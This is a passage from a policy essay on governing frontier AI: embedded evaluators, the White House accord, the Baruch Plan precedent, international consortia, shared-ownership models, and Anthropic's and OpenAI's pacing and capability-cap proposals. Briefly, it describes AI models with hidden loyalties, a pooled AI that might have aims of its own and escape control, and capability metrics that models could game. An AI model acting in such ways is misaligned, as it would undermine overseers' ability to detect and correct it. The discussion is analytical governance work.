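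In its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the assessment's findings depended on them, so readers could at least tell that important evidence was missing. Access to confidential documents had already revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the report, the company was less certain and considered a more than twofold speed-up plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one main indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

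Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, including a shared research centre. Anthropic can also revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. This is a strong objection to relying on METR to stop a plot, but an evaluator without legal powers could still expose one.

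OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced similar arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using four organizations makes it less likely that one group's mistakes or personal ties will compromise the whole assessment, if their assignments overlap.

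The US government has asked for broader measures. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The companies later accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

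These checks cover only part of what Davidson and colleagues recommend. Amodei's pledge gives evaluators a role in assessing training processes as well as finished models, which could help them find a hidden loyalty. It doesn't include records of how executives use the strongest models, which would be more relevant to exclusive access. The accord's commitments with deadlines apply to the companies, not to the government's own use of AI. They would do little to stop a president from building an openly loyal automated army, and the director of national intelligence, who chairs the White House task force, serves under the president. Preventing such a coup would depend on legislatures, courts and the armed forces.

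### Why sceptics think existing checks would hold

Many experts doubt that AI will transform power so completely. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without producing a military technology that lets one side defeat all the others. If this view is right, a would-be ruler would still have to overcome the law, competitors and dissent within their own organization.

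The law is a strong check on a company but a weaker one on a head of state who commands the police. An executive with a highly capable AI but no army can still go to prison, and the authorities can cut off the electricity to a data centre. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office in April 2025, but by then lawmakers had ended martial law and the troops had withdrawn. If he had commanded an army of machines that obeyed only him, a court ruling might have achieved little.

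A coup is also harder while several companies have models of similar strength, because rivals could help the authorities detect an attack, repair security flaws or expose propaganda. The close race among public models in 2026 supports the sceptics, although it doesn't show how far apart the internal models are. Competitors can't easily detect a hidden loyalty in another company's system, and they might not be able to help if a government had already given one supplier control of its military AI.

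When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Employees could use the same threat against a leader who tried to seize power, but at OpenAI they used it to overrule the board, which was supposed to oversee the chief executive. The threat worked because the company could not operate without them, and it may weaken as AI does more of their work. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and does a growing share of the research. Developers could train AI agents to refuse illegal orders and report them to outsiders, but the company's leaders would have to approve that training and leave it in place.

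## A single joint project: the Baruch Plan and its AI successors

Promises and outside checks leave control of a leading technology with whoever built it. Governments could instead put it under a joint authority. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### The offer of 1946

America, Britain and the Soviet Union decided in December 1945 to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The American government then asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal for a plan. In its March 1946 report, the committee concluded that inspection was too weak to be the main method of control, according to a history by Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. The committee proposed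 an international authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. If anyone else owned a plant that could make this material, that would be a violation whatever the plant was for.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the commission on June 14, 1946, calling it "a choice between the quick and the dead", as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) recounts. The authority would control atomic energy from the mine onwards, all work on atomic weapons would stop, and inspectors would investigate violations. Baruch added penalties for violators, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

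The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. Most UN members sided with the United States at the time, so majority rule could have let the Soviet Union's rivals punish it. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, then agreeing on controls later.

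Neither side stopped work during the talks. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, and the Soviet Union was secretly building its own using information its spies had obtained from Los Alamos. The commission approved the American plan in December with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Later agreements were more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, relies on the inspections that Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had thought too weak, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons for the time being.

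### Who gives up an advantage first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted atomic weapons abolished, but each wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. If a working agreement is worth 10 points to each side, but receiving everything and giving nothing is worth 12, whoever moves second will quit. If the two sides instead take turns over six equal rounds, neither is ever more than one round ahead, so quitting gains 2 points, compared with 10 for finishing.

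Countries can scrap bombs a few at a time, but knowledge is harder to exchange gradually. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the United States had scrapped its last one. Once the Soviet Union had opened its territory to inspectors, it could not have taken back what they had learned about where its factories were.

Amadori and colleagues describe a similar offer for AI that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed. The United States would wait until it was clearly winning, then promise China and others noninterference and a share of the benefits if they agreed to stop the spread of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects them to accept because they would know they could not win. The Soviet Union did not believe that in 1946, and it caught up within about three years. A larger lead might persuade a rival that it had lost, but it would also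 make the promise of noninterference harder to believe. Patell and Guest offer some hope, since a rival may need to trust such a promise only until it catches up or gains some other advantage.

The comparison with 1946 fails in several ways. One government owned every atomic bomb then, whereas several companies now have AI models of similar strength, and their governments would have to take control of the models before pooling them. A thief can copy a finished AI model, but a country that wants plutonium has to build reactors. Atomic power stations were still years away in 1946, so the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have disrupted little existing business, while an AI authority would take over products that companies already sell. A pooled AI, unlike a stockpile of uranium, might also have aims of its own, so putting it in one secure place would not remove the danger of losing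 control of it.

### A consortium with a legal monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the closest AI counterpart to the Baruch Plan. A treaty would make one international facility the only legal developer of advanced AI in the world. The United States and China might lead the project, but every country could join and share the benefits. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would remain legal everywhere.

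This plan would control computer chips much as the Baruch Plan would have controlled fissile material. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a fixed amount of computation. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries outside the treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in about a month.

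Better algorithms would weaken the limit by letting developers get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed fell by two thirds every year, after five years about four of those chips could do in a month what once took a thousand. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the limit over time, but the authorities would eventually have to police machines that a small business could own. Fissile material is easier to control in this respect, because no discovery lets a country build a bomb from a few grams of uranium.

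Countries would race much less if every capable country joined and followed the rules. Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to more capable ones only after proving those safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody knows how to prove that a large foundation model is safe, so the consortium might amount to a worldwide pause during which research continued. A cautious government could want that, but the promised benefits would arrive late, and members might lose patience.

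Power would be extremely concentrated if the project succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on broad membership to keep the consortium fair, but for security they recommend letting only a few carefully vetted people do the most advanced research. The proposal does not specify voting rules or who could dismiss the directors. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralization could slow safety research, and they allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

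### One Western project

A smaller version would merge only the Western developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that such a project would work closely with the US government. It would end most racing among Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. It would also end useful competition, in which companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

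The effect on the race with China is much less clear. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own developers. If the United States were six months ahead, and merging gained it three months but gained China four, the lead would shrink to five months. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic, and a government that had created it to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. China might also blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, to slow the project down.

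The effect on model theft is similarly hard to predict. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on government expertise, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks merging might do more to keep models from terrorists or small states than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have a stronger motive to do so.

Forethought worries mainly that a single project would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have the skill and the incentive to expose abuses, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Officials could let many companies adapt the models and compete to sell them. But they could also withdraw that permission, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that merging would "probably" do more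 harm than good. It also says that readers shouldn't be very confident of the opposite.

A later Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, tentatively favors an AGI project shared by several governments over a purely American one, regulated private companies or a UN project. These positions are compatible, because partner governments could restrain each other in a way that departments of one government might not. The note still lists abuse of power among the dangers. It describes a UN project as more legitimate and more likely to include China, but harder to achieve and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, where the veto that divided the two sides in 1946 still exists. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's collection of this work, describes most of it as unfinished research that the organization doesn't plan to continue.

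### Shares instead of a treaty

Twenty years after his paper on singletons, Bostrom proposed spreading ownership of the leading AI company or companies instead of creating a new authority (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). People, investment funds and governments everywhere could buy shares, including governments that compete with the country hosting the company. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the company and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalize it. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly approximates this model. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

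In the one-company version, governments could help the company get far ahead by subsidizing it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. Racing within the host country would then decrease because the company would have no serious rivals there. Racing from abroad would decrease only if holding shares in the company made rival governments less eager to build their own AGI.

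Suppose the first AGI is worth 100 points, and a rival state that races has a 30% chance of building it. Without shares, the rival expects 30 points from racing and nothing from holding back. With a 20% stake in the leading company, it gets 20 points by holding back and expects 44 by racing, 30 from its own project and 14 from the 70% chance that it loses but still has its shares. It would still race unless it thought racing had more than about a 55% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroyed everything. Bostrom similarly concludes, without using numbers, that shares would not make today's rivals stop racing but might persuade them to if the danger became overwhelmingly clear.

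Control of the company depends on voting rights as well as ownership. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the founders might hold some of the 1,000-vote shares. If 1% of all shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but the basic model doesn't guarantee this.

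The proposal nevertheless compares well with nationalization on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. Bostrom puts the coefficient for the world's stock ownership at about 0.90–0.92. If the United States nationalized AGI and every American had an equal share, the coefficient for AGI ownership would be about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of humanity would own no share. The comparison covers only ownership, not founders' extra votes or the host government's power over the company.

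Foreign investors would also face the problem of 1946, because they would pay first and then depend on the United States to keep its word once it had an AGI on its territory. Bostrom suggests putting some of the company's data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. He also mentions hardware that a set number of parties acting together could disable. These safeguards are weaker if the United States can copy the model onto chips at home.

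### Several developers with a speed limit

By late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies were proposing to slow or cap development without merging their projects. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work could no longer keep up with capabilities. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of self-improvement and the overall pace of progress.

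The limit on self-improvement would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could become longer. The company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

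Waiting 60 days to use a new model for research delays progress by much less than 60 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 30% faster, 60 days of work with the old one would have taken 46 days with the new one, so the delay is 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait after every new model delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

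The wait could also limit the leader's dominance. Anthropic's pledge applies to models that advance the frontier of capabilities. A law with the same test would hold back the leader while followers kept using models that only matched earlier ones, so the gap would shrink. The American lead over other countries would shrink in the same way if only American companies waited. The best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind the best public models, which is less than the four-month delay, although unreleased models make the real American lead larger.

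Critics who want a much longer slowdown therefore give priority to an agreement with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The leading country would have to make the first concession, which the United States refused to do in 1946, though a pause is easier to reverse than disarmament. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to cooperate with China on safety but keep restricting its access to chips.

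### A cap on intelligence

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Under the proposal, there would still be several developers, since competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty. The education researcher Stephen Downes dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). His criticism is fair to a version without numbers, though too harsh on the principle.

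OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

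The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates the first objection. Its evolved scaffold more than doubled a model's score on programming tasks without changing the model's parameters, so its perplexity stayed the same. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A cap on perplexity alone would therefore constrain training on human text most and open-ended methods least, although open-ended methods may be more likely to produce a runaway lead.

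None of these company proposals binds other countries. Al Jazeera reported that on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Such a framework could set common rules without placing AI under international ownership, which makes it less ambitious than the Baruch Plan and easier to join. A year is still a very short time to reach an agreement. Bostrom points out that the UN's main AI report of 2024 proposed only modest steps, such as a scientific panel, and that a body able to enforce rules could take years or decades to build.

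### Whether the rules favour the companies in front

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September that Anthropic wanted to help set the pace of a race it was winning. Karpf favours regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself.

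Rules can protect large companies. Audits that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but half if it earns $100 million. A cap that stops everyone at the same level could also help the leaders keep their customers and reputation. It could also prevent newcomers from overtaking them with a better method.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has advocated regulation despite such accusations, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The company is a poor judge of its own motives, so the design of the rules is better evidence. A wait that applies only to frontier models hurts the leader most, and lawmakers could exempt small developers from expensive audits. They could also let an independent agency set the limits, which would answer much of Karpf's objection. The charge applies more strongly to Bostrom's one-company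 version, in which the government would deliberately hinder the company's competitors.
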